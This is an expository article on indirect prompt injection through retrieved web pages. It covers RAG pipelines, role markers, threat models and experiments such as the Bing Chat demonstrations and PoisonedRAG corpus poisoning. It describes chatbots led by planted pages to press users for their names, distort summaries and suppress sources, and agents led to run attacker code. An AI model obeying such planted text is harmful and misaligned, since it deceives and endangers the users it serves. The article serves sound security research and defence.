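# Prompt injection through retrieved web pages: the threat model and the evidence for it

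## How text from a web page reaches a language model

Prompt injection is a security weakness of software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes in text and predicts how it should continue. Developers steer the model by writing instructions into that text, and training has made it good at following them. If the text also contains instructions from someone neither the developer nor the user has reason to trust, the model may follow those too.

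Web search constantly gives language models text from web pages, most of it written by strangers. On its own, a model can draw only on training data that ends at a cut-off date, which is little help with today's news or a shop's current prices. Companies therefore connect models to search engines through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question.

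As a harmless example, suppose a user asks a chatbot when a small maritime museum opens on Sundays. One of the pages the system fetches is by a local blogger. It lists the hours correctly, but it also contains a sentence asking AI readers to mention the blogger's guided harbour walk. Whether the answer mentions the walk depends on how the system processes the page before passing it to the model.

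### Crawling and indexing

After a page is published, a search service still has to find it, usually with a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages. OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot crawler collects pages for ChatGPT's search answers, while its GPTBot crawler collects text that may go into training future models. Site owners can allow or refuse each one separately through robots.txt, a file of requests to crawlers, and a change takes about a day to affect search. Another OpenAI program, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's question calls for it. Because a user triggers the visit, the robots.txt rules may not apply.

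So the blogger's sentence can arrive through a collection that OpenAI built in advance, or through a live visit. (Training is another way for web text to influence a model, but it works on the model itself, long before anybody asks about the museum.)

The service adds the downloaded pages to an index that it can search quickly. The indexed pages form the corpus, the collection from which the system retrieves. Google tells site owners that a page can appear in the AI answers on Google Search if the page is in the ordinary index, it is eligible to appear in Search with a snippet, and the site's settings include it in the AI features. The same conditions apply to the blogger's page and the museum's, and special files or markup for AI systems make no difference.

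### Ranking and extraction

The system often searches with different words from the user's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard pipeline in which the software first rewrites the question as one or more precise queries, splitting it up if the answer needs several facts. In Google's version, "query fan-out", the model sends out a set of related queries at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google's examples include a query for the best herbicides and another about preventing weeds. A question about Sunday hours might likewise produce a query about visiting the harbour, and that query could retrieve the blog.

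The search may compare keywords or meanings. To compare meanings, the system uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reduces the pipeline to three steps: embed the question, retrieve the nearest documents, and let the model act on both. Commercial search engines do more. Google's AI answers, for example, also rely on the company's core ranking systems and on systems that block spam. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a pipeline in which a second ranking pass sorts the candidates again and only the top few go forward, so text on a page ranked fortieth does not affect the answer.

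A page that makes the cut still needs trimming. Raw web pages carry menus, advertisements and code, and can run to more text than a model accepts. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) sets out the usual remedies and their weaknesses:

| Method | How it works | Weakness | The blogger's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction model | A language model picks out or copies the relevant parts | Slow, and slower the more text it has to extract | A model already meets it at this stage |
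| HTML rules | Fixed rules pull content out of the page's code | Hard to fit to the question | Probably survives if it stands in the body of the post |
| Chunk selection | Software cuts the page into pieces and keeps those closest to the question | Does not isolate the page's main content | Survives if it shares a piece with the opening hours |

The last column is inferred from how each method works, not measured. Some systems skip text extraction. According to Google, browser agents may look at screenshots, the page's underlying structure or the accessibility tree, a simplified outline made for screen readers. The model can read only what is in the page representation, the form in which the page reaches it.

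The software then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can read when it writes its answer. In the pipeline described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, this step removes duplicates, checks that the passages cover different sides of the question, favours recent or specialised sources, and attaches a source, address and date to each passage. For the museum question, the window might hold the developer's instructions, the user's question, a passage from the museum's site and a passage from the blog, with the request about the harbour walk somewhere in the middle. The model writes its answer from this text and cites the pages it used.

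### One sequence of tokens

Software cuts the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them to the language model as a single stream. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem entirely to this arrangement, because nothing at run time separates the trusted parts from the rest.

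Developers label the parts of the text a model receives. OpenAI (2025) has published the labelling scheme, called harmony, for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a special opening marker, a header that names a role, another marker, the content and a closing marker. The five roles are "system" for basic settings, "developer" for the application developer's instructions, "user" for the question, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for results from tools such as web search. When the model requests a search, the software runs it, appends the result to the sequence as a tool message, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. Other model families use entirely different markers for the same roles, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, because each family was trained on its own template.

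In harmony, the labels also determine which instructions take priority in a conflict, in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, uses the name Chain of Command for the general principle that instructions carry different authority depending on whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the first version of that specification, from May 2024, under which instructions inside tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions". A model that followed this rule would treat the sentence on the blog as information that the blog's owner wants publicity, and would answer with the Sunday hours.

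But the rule describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and no separate software enforces it. In a conventional program, a parser divides input into parts according to a fixed grammar, and once it has classed something as data, the program never executes it as a command. In a language model, the role markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they enclose, and the network processes them together. Whether a marker changes how the model treats that text depends on what the model has learnt about markers.

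*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to tell system text from user text relied on shortcuts, such as the type of task or how near a passage was to the start of the input. With one training set, a model learnt to treat earlier tokens as instructions and later ones as data, even though the input contained markers showing the role of each part. The paper tentatively suggests that pre-training on ordinary text gives models a strong sense of where the input begins but much less practice with role markers, which are rare in such text.

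In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the labels of each of the five roles in turn, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. It assigned the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83% when every label was removed. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user labels, the style of the text outweighed the label, with probabilities of 85% for "reasoning" and 2% for "user".

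They repeated the test on several models using text written in the style of a user but labeled as tool output, the combination that matters for web search. The probes gave only a 9% to 20% probability that the text was tool output. If labels determined the result, the probes should have identified it as tool output almost every time.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary does not exist in the model's internal representation. This goes somewhat further than their measurements, which come mainly from the middle layers, and the model could record the label in a form these probes do not detect. Still, the model can override the label because of how a passage is written, so the label is a poor barrier against attackers, who choose how to write their pages.

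In an ordinary model, a given word enters the network as the same numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a web page. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers for data, so that the two differ from the first layer on. Models built this way scored better at keeping instructions and data apart, even without special safety training, so the missing boundary is partly a result of current design. However, the network must still learn to use this difference, and better scores don't guarantee that it will always keep the two apart.

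### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A careless website might build a command by pasting a visitor's name into prewritten SQL, and a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL as a name can then get the database to execute it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the name separately, so that the database can never interpret the name as part of the command.

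In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated told it to do something else. The next day, 12 September, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had already used the phrase that May, the same month that Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". Willison pointed out that developers were building products on GPT-3 by pasting users' text into prepared prompts, much as websites vulnerable to SQL injection paste it into database queries. He hoped the same fix would work, with instructions and data given as separate inputs, but noted in an update that one GPT-3 variant already had separate inputs and still followed instructions in the input meant for data. Four days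 after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture of language models.

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, agrees that in both attacks a system executes something its designers meant as data. But he argues that the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. A database distinguishes instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and a parameterised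 query enforces that distinction. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer some instructions or mark passages as data, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. He argues that, unlike the usual confused deputy, a language model can't be repaired, so designers should limit what a deceived model can do and perhaps not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable. His wording, "very possible", is appropriately cautious because the argument concerns how today's models work, and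 *ASIDE* is one attempt to change that.

Another difference is that the system fetches a web page so that the page can change the answer, whereas a visitor's name should never change a database command. If the blogger had simply given the wrong Sunday hours, the chatbot might have repeated them even though the page contained no instructions, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not have prevented the error.

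### Direct and indirect injection, answers and actions

Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the person typing the input is the attacker. A few days later, users did the same to a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work, and they soon had it producing absurd replies on demand. Direct injection mainly puts the operator at risk.

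Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will later read on behalf of someone other than the attacker. The NCSC's example is a job applicant who puts an instruction in a CV, knowing that the recruiter may have a model score it. The blogger's sentence is a mild example of the same type. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this form is more worrying for RAG systems because the attacker can place the text long in advance and never touch the chatbot, one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that checks only what users type won't catch it.

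The harm that can follow depends on what the model is connected to. If a system only answers questions, the immediate damage is a bad answer, which the reader may then act on. For an agent, a system in which a language model can also act with tools such as a browser or email, David C puts the potential impact at the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The two categories overlap, because a chatbot that decides to search, opens a result and looks for a phrase on the page, as OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to do, is using tools even if its output looks like a plain answer.

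### The first demonstrations

The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Their work started partly from the unintended effect of a user's post criticizing Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search chatbot. When somebody asked the chatbot to look that user up, it read the post and gave hostile replies. Greshake and colleagues investigated what a person could achieve by deliberately publishing text that changes a chatbot's behavior.

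The first version of *More than you've asked for*, dated 23 February 2023, used only mock applications built on an older GPT-3 model, with a search tool that returned material the researchers had prepared. The results were mixed, and the model often failed to follow planted text that told it to coax users into revealing their real names. The May 2023 version added GPT-4 and Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and the same kind of attack worked much better there. Bing Chat asked for the user's name and, if the user held back, could ask again later in the conversation.

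In other demonstrations, the researchers got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly and to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When told to suppress *The New York Times* as a source, it ran its own searches to justify doing so. In one session, it cited an article about the newspaper losing its Twitter verification badge as evidence that it had lost credibility. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts but accepted the same prompts from a web page.

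These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates. The researchers say that measuring them in open-ended conversations was too complex and left it for later, though their prompts often worked at the first attempt. Planted text aimed at a code-completion tool, however, lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The researchers reported the vulnerability to OpenAI and Microsoft.

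The Bing Chat tests also skipped most of the steps the museum page has to go through to reach a model. To avoid exposing real users, the researchers opened local files in Microsoft's Edge browser instead of publishing pages online. A Bing Chat sidebar could read whatever page was on the screen, so no crawler had to find the text and no ranking system had to choose it over competing pages. Greshake and colleagues believed that the attacks would also work through public search, and cited anecdotes of people who had put instructions for chatbots on their personal pages. Almost three years later, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* still objected that such experiments show what a model does with a page after receiving it, but not whether an ordinary question would retrieve the page.

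## What the attacker is assumed to control, know and want

A planted page can change an answer only if the search system picks the page and the model then responds to it as the attacker intends. In the Bing Chat demonstrations, the researchers picked the page themselves. Other researchers make the attack easier or harder in other ways, for example by giving the attacker the user's question in advance or by allowing only one planted page. These assumptions make up the threat model, and an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without them.

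### Retrieval and response

Let q be the user's question and D the corpus. The attacker publishes a page, a, and the system searches D with a added. It passes the K documents that best match q to the model. The attacker hopes for a chosen output, y*. The attack succeeds when a is one of the K documents and the model answers y*, so:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(y* given retrieved)

Suppose the system retrieves the attacker's page a for 30% of the relevant questions, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer y* in 2% of the cases where it receives a. The attack then succeeds on 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6% of the relevant questions, or 600 out of 100,000. That rate gives an attacker poor odds of deceiving one particular person, but it may be enough for a seller who gains 600 recommendations for the price of a web page.

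*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) arrives at this division by treating the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a set of target questions and a false answer for each, then tries to maximise the share of questions that get their false answer. This formulation yields a retrieval condition (the planted text is among the K documents) and a generation condition (the model gives the false answer when the planted text is its only context). *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter generation condition, under which the model must choose the planted claim over the correct evidence. That is closer to web search, where the model normally receives the attacker's page alongside K − 1 others.

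In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, the system retrieves only the five documents that match the question most closely (K = 5). The attacker cannot see the corpus, so they don't know how closely a page must match to be retrieved. Text that helps a page get retrieved may not change the answer. Zou and colleagues point out that a text identical to the question would match it extremely well but might not mislead the model.

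The formula is exact only if both percentages describe the same questions. Suppose half the questions are obscure, with few competing pages. For these, the system retrieves page a 60% of the time, and the model then gives y* 4% of the time. For the popular half, the system never retrieves the page, and the model never gives y* even when a researcher hands it the page directly. Averaged over all the questions, the figures are 30% and 2%, and their product is 0.6%. The true rate is half of 60% × 4%, or 1.2%. This error can easily occur when one study measures retrieval and another measures the model's response.

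The formula also counts answers that the model would have given anyway as successes for the attacker. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an assistant chose among three products, one of which belonged to the attacker. In one test environment, the assistant recommended the attacker's product in 42.9% of trials when the text about it was neutral. Any study of recommendations therefore needs a comparison run without the attack.

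### A definition of injection

In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) proposed what they describe as the first formal framework for prompt injection. In this framework, a task consists of an instruction and some data. The user's task is the target task, and the application joins its instruction to its data and sends both to the model. An attack changes the data so that the application carries out a different task, the injected task, instead. In their example, a hiring manager asks whether an applicant has at least three years' experience with a programming library. The applicant's CV is the data, and the injected task is to answer "yes".

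With this definition, researchers can check whether the application performed the injected task. But the definition applies only once the attacker's text is part of the data, so it covers the model's response and leaves out retrieval. It also fits web search only loosely, because there the data is K documents joined together, and the attacker may have written just one of them.

The phrase "instead of the target task" also fits poorly when a chatbot does both the user's task and the attacker's. For example, it might give the museum's correct Sunday hours and then recommend the blogger's harbour walk. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, account for such cases by recording whether an injection aims to disrupt the user's task or preserve it. This is one of nine properties they use to classify a planted instruction together with the user's task and the system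 that reads it. The blogger's sentence preserves the task, and a good answer around it could make the advertisement easier to believe.

### What the attacker controls

Researchers mostly agree on what the attacker cannot change, and their assumptions fit an outsider who controls only a website. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tests a defence for agents and assumes that the attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's turn, the tool definitions or the model's text generation settings. Liu and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker cannot change the instruction and that nobody has tampered with the model.

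Some research on poisoned corpora assumes an attacker with more control than a stranger on the web is likely to have. Chen and colleagues compare the assumptions behind twelve earlier attacks, counting variants separately. Three need a secret trigger in the user's question, and one of these, TrojanRAG, also requires the attacker to retrain the retriever.

The attacker controls only text somewhere on the web. Ahmed and colleagues describe two ways to place it. The attacker can publish a page and rely on the system to retrieve it, or submit text through an ordinary channel that feeds the system's documents, such as a product review or a support ticket.

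Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should fix their sequence of actions before reading any page. They consider only attackers who add content to somebody else's site, such as reviewers, sellers and advertisers. They trust the site's owner, because an owner who attacked visitors would risk the site's reputation. That assumption is sensible for an agent shopping at a well-known retailer, but it is too narrow for web search, where the owner may be the attacker and a new site has no reputation to lose.

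Other studies give the attacker a narrower role. Wang and colleagues assume a seller who controls only the text about its own product and knows nothing about the user. The assistant does know the user's needs and history, so it can supply personal reasons for buying that the seller could not have written. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) assumes a buyer, vendor or software contributor who can alter whatever they would normally write, such as the evidence in a refund dispute.

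The number of planted texts matters a great deal. Zou and colleagues report their main results with five for each target question. If the system also retrieves five texts (K = 5), the attacker's texts can fill every place and leave the model no correct page to compare them with. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question, and Chen and colleagues allow only one document in total.

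A limit of one page helps show how little an attacker needs, but it is rather strict, since a site owner can publish a separate page for every question. Getting five pages past a commercial ranking system is harder, so Zou and colleagues' assumption looks generous in that setting.

| Study | Text under the attacker's control | What the attacker knows | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any addition to the data | That the application uses a language model | Not specified |
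| Zou and colleagues | Several texts per question | The question; in one of two settings, also the retriever's parameters | None from the language model |
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* | One item | The question, but not the corpus | Output of the embedding model |
| Chen and colleagues | One document | A genuine document on the subject, but no user questions, corpus or models | None from the target; the attacker uses substitute models |
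| Piet and colleagues | A review, listing, advertisement or post on another's site | Not specified | Not specified |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whatever the attacker's role normally supplies | The kinds of decision involved, but not the exact task | None during the task |
| Wang and colleagues | Text about the attacker's own product | The product, but not the user | None; the text stays fixed |
| Russinovich | Content that reaches the model through tools | Up to the model's weights and the exact defence | From visible outputs to full internal calculations |

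### What a stranger could know

In six of the twelve attacks that Chen and colleagues compare, the attacker must know the exact wording of the user's question. In five others, the attacker must know its topic. The remaining attack, LIAR, requires neither, but the attacker has to know other documents in the corpus.

It is unrealistic to assume that an outside attacker knows the exact wording of a user's question. People phrase the same question in many ways, and the system often rewrites it before searching, so the attacker's page may have to match a query that even the user has not seen. But the attacker can still guess some of what people will ask, such as a museum's Sunday hours. Of the assumptions about the question, the one Chen and colleagues make fits an outside attacker best. Their attacker has no real user questions, but starts from a genuine document and uses a language model to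 imagine what different people might ask about it. They then test the planted document on real questions that they had kept back.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks meant to have an overall effect on unknown future ones. An attack's success rate on known questions is weak evidence of how well it would work on unknown ones, because the attacker may have fitted the page to the exact wording of the known questions.

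Several studies call their attacker "black-box", meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the system, but they assume different levels of access to the embedding model. For Zou and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot even send text to the retriever. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, the black-box attacker can send text to the embedding model and read the numbers it returns. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), would call this access "gray-box".

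Access to the embedding model is a realistic assumption for a company chatbot built on a model that OpenAI sells to any developer, provided the attacker can find out which model it is. The assumption is too generous to the attacker for a commercial search engine that combines several private ranking systems. Zou and colleagues also test a white-box attacker, who has the retriever's parameters, and defend this partly by pointing out that Nvidia's ChatRTX program uses a public embedding model by default. That argument applies to ChatRTX and similar software, but not to Google Search.

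Some studies assume the attacker has less access to the language model and the corpus than a real attacker would have. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker cannot query the target's language model, but anyone can open an account with a public chatbot. They also assume the attacker cannot read the corpus. On the public web, an attacker cannot download the search engine's index, but can search for the target question and read many of the competing pages. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies attackers by their access to the models and their knowledge of the data. A stranger with a website would have no inside access to the models but partial knowledge of the data.

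The studies perhaps differ most in how much feedback they assume the attacker gets. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker plants the text before the agent starts work and cannot watch it reason. Russinovich gives his strongest attacker the exact adjustment that his defence makes inside the model. An outsider would not have this information for a commercial chatbot, but including it tests whether the defence depends on secrecy. Liu and colleagues say that a result is more impressive when an attack assumes less about what the attacker knows and can do, or when a defence assumes more.

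A real attacker probably has more chances to retry than in an experiment that allows none, but fewer than in one that allows thousands of immediate retries. Anyone can ask a public chatbot a question and see whether their page affected the answer, but after editing the page, they may have to wait for the crawler to return before they can test it again.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds persistence to the usual list of an attacker's position, knowledge and goal. If an agent saves planted text in its long-term memory, the text may affect a conversation weeks later. The two-factor formula covers a single question, so it would miss this delayed effect.

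### What the attacker wants

The chosen output y* is often a set of acceptable outputs. With the same page and model, the attacker will succeed at least as often when any mention of the harbour walk counts as when the answer must recommend it warmly. Researchers can therefore compare success rates only when they know which outputs each study accepted.

The simplest attacker goal to test is making the model output a fixed word, because a program can search the answer for it. Chang and colleagues give the example of a web page that tries to replace a summary with a one-word reply. Such a reply may do little harm, so a high success rate would show that the model follows planted instructions, but not that it would tell a damaging lie.

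A specific false answer takes more judgement to score. Zou and colleagues give the example of a system that names Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, as the head of OpenAI. The model could word that claim in many ways, so Chen and colleagues count any answer that means the same or implies it as a success. The attacker also has to overcome any correct evidence on the other pages, which might be easier with an invented detail about an obscure museum than with a false claim about a famous company.

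When the attacker wants a favourable recommendation, the assistant's answer may contain no false statement to find. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* gives the example of an apartment listing that gets an agent to recommend it even though another listing fits the user's preferences better. The seller ultimately wants a customer, and a recommendation doesn't always produce one. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the assistant recommended the attacker's product in 97.9% of trials, but the user, played by the same language model, accepted it in only 34.0%.

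Some attackers only want the system to refuse or fail to answer a legitimate question, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* classes as an attack on availability. They don't need to supply a believable alternative answer, and many kinds of failure would achieve their goal.

If the system is an agent, y* may be an action. Russinovich distinguishes hijacking a tool, such as making an agent send an email nobody asked for, from manipulating a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient. Piet and colleagues make a similar distinction between control-flow hijacking, which makes the agent depart from its task, and outcome manipulation, which changes the result of the task. In their example of outcome manipulation, an agent sets out to buy a watch from a well-known brand and buys a copy from a less reputable one. A forced answer from a chatbot is closer to outcome manipulation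 than to control-flow hijacking, because the system still appears to be doing what the user asked.

### Is a false statement an injection?

Suppose the blogger deliberately gives false Sunday hours, without including any instructions, and the chatbot repeats them. The attacker has obtained the target output y*, and the two-factor formula still applies. Researchers disagree about whether this is prompt injection.

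Piet and colleagues exclude ordinary false or misleading content from their threat model because, they argue, it would also deceive a person or a conventional program. Their example is an agent asked to buy the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. The threat model covers a review that tells the agent to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair, but not positive reviews planted on the second-best pair within the budget. Liu and colleagues lean toward the same exclusion, noting that "prompt" means an instruction, or an instruction with data, and "not bare data".

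Research on corpus poisoning counts planted false statements as attacks because it covers any method an attacker uses to produce a wrong answer. Zou and colleagues treat planted falsehoods as distinct from prompt injection, which they consider easier to detect because it contains instructions. Tran and colleagues list both under attacks on accuracy, whether the planted page serves as misleading evidence or carries an instruction.

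Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, imagine an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email is dangerous if the approval is fake. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals, and an agent with no way to check cannot tell the two apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally from this example that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

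They tested two of Meta's detectors for prompt injection, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either did or didn't claim that someone had authorised the assistant to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is a little less damning than it looks, because the detectors saw only the email and not what the user had authorised. But this also illustrates the researchers' point that the wording alone doesn't settle whether a message is an attack.

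OpenAI has run into the same difficulty. *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as a third party misleading the model with malicious instructions, but one of its examples is an email containing "misinformation that tricks the model" into sharing bank statements. OpenAI writes in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* that, for fully developed attacks, detecting a malicious input becomes the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie.

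### Authority as the dividing line

Wang and colleagues take another approach and describe indirect prompt injection as an "authority mismatch". The writer of a web page has authority over what the page contains, and the provider of a tool has authority over the data it returns, but neither has authority to redefine the user's task or direct the user's agent. An injection succeeds when the system fails to make this distinction and lets planted text steer it as if the text came from someone entitled to give orders.

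Chu calls the same failure "principal trust inversion", meaning that an agent treats web pages as highly trustworthy even though they come last in a ranking much like OpenAI's Chain of Command.

This account explains why the same words can be harmless in one setting and an attack in another. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should say that the document contains this instruction. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, sending the report is part of the task. Russinovich excludes cases of the second kind from his tests because obeying may well be correct.

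Zhang and colleagues extend the idea from instructions to statements. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues class the false claim as an injection, even if it contains no command, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about the damage would count as misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

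Two annotators checked the 111 cases that the researchers first designed. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the attacker controlled the text and could have written it, and 98.2% on whether accepting it would cause the harm described. Agreement was lower, though still high, at 84.7% on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision against the attacker, even though these cases were written to make the question of authority explicit.

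People searching the web rarely say which source has authority over the answer. Someone who asks when the museum opens on Sundays names no official source. The museum's own site is a better authority than a blog, but the blog may be more accurate if the site is out of date and the blogger visited last week. On questions such as which museum is most worth seeing, no page has authority over the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that context may establish authority even when the user doesn't, and they exclude such cases from their benchmark without claiming that they fall outside prompt injection. Their definition works well when an official record exists, as with a refund, but gives much less guidance when someone asks a chatbot an open question.

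When measuring forced answers, it seems best to use "injection" only for planted instructions and to count planted falsehoods separately, even though both can produce the same answer y*. They need different remedies because separating instructions from data does not stop falsehoods.

An experiment can also separate the effect of misinformation from the effect of an injected instruction. A researcher could give the model a neutral page, then the same page with a false claim, and then the page with both the claim and an instruction to repeat it. The increase in how often the model repeats the claim between the first and second pages would measure the effect of misinformation, and any further increase with the third would measure what the instruction adds. Without the second page, a researcher may attribute to prompt injection an error that the false claim alone would have caused.

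### Requests not to be summarised

Some instructions on web pages come from publishers who object to AI systems using their work. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) use "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that site owners, contributors or adversaries embed in web resources. The purposes they found include protecting content, detecting AI bots and manipulating reputations.

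Suppose a blogger's page asks AI systems not to summarise it. Under the definition by Liu and colleagues, this is an injection if it makes the application decline the user's task and do something else. Piet and colleagues would exclude it, since they trust site owners. On the authority account, the blogger has no right to command the user's chatbot but does have some say over how their own writing is used. Publishers already make similar requests through robots.txt, which few people would call an attack.

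Whether a publisher's request to a chatbot counts as an attack depends largely on how far the request reaches. If the publisher asks the chatbot to leave one page out of its answer, this affects only the publisher's own text. The chatbot could tell the user about the request and take the opening hours from the museum's site. If the publisher tries to make the chatbot abandon the whole question, this is an attack on availability because it deprives the user of other people's information, even if the publisher's complaint about AI companies is fair.

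Some instructions on web pages come from publishers protecting their work, and others from people trying to deceive. A model receives both as instructions from a web page, and a test could score obedience to either in the same way. A count of instructions on the public web will therefore include both kinds, and you can't tell from the total alone how many of the writers are attackers.

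## Experiments on whether the attacker's page is retrieved

Researchers can measure retrieval, the first factor in the formula, without querying a language model. They plant a text in a corpus, run a set of questions through the search system and count how often the text is among the K documents the system would pass to the model. Most of these experiments search by embeddings alone, which is much simpler than commercial web search.

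### Ranking by similarity

To compare the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for a question and a document, search systems usually use cosine similarity. The system multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, and a single number rarely has a plain meaning. This example uses only two, one for how much a text concerns opening times and one for how much it concerns the maritime museum. The question about Sunday hours becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the museum's visitor page becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every list in this example has length 1 as a vector, so no division is needed, and the page scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

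| Document | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Museum's visitor page | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Tourist office's list of Sunday opening times | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Library's opening hours | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Blog post about the museum's ships | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If K = 2, the system passes only the visitor page and the tourist office's list to the model. The score a new page needs therefore depends on the competing pages. Here it would need to score above 0.94, or above 0.80 if the tourist office took its list offline.

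### Tests that start with the page already in context

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao, Luo and Yu, USENIX Security 2026) argues that most earlier tests of indirect injection left out the retrieval step. In some, the user asked the assistant to respond to the latest email, which was the malicious text. In others, the attack worked only if the user's question contained special trigger words.

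The shortcut is reasonable for an agent that a user sends to one particular page. For search, it can overstate or understate the attack's success, because the words that help a text get retrieved may also change how the model responds to it. The researchers tested this with ten questions about a real archive of company emails. When they put a malicious instruction straight into the context of a group of cooperating GPT-4o agents, the agents ran the attacker's code in 58% of trials. When the agents had to retrieve the email, which now also contained text matched to the question, the rate was 80%. In a different test, with a single agent and a phishing link, one version of the matched text lowered the rate from 77% to 66%. Ten questions are too few to measure differences of this size precisely, but the results are another reason for caution when multiplying rates from separate studies.

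### Five planted texts for a known question

Two teams included retrieval in their 2024 experiments, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three standard datasets, whose corpora hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each question they planted five false texts, enough to fill all five places in the retrieved results.

The attacker, who had no access to the retriever, filled 96% of the places in the search results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 100% on HotpotQA, where answers combine several facts. The attacker filled 89% on MS MARCO, which uses web documents collected through Bing. Google's PaLM 2 model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO.

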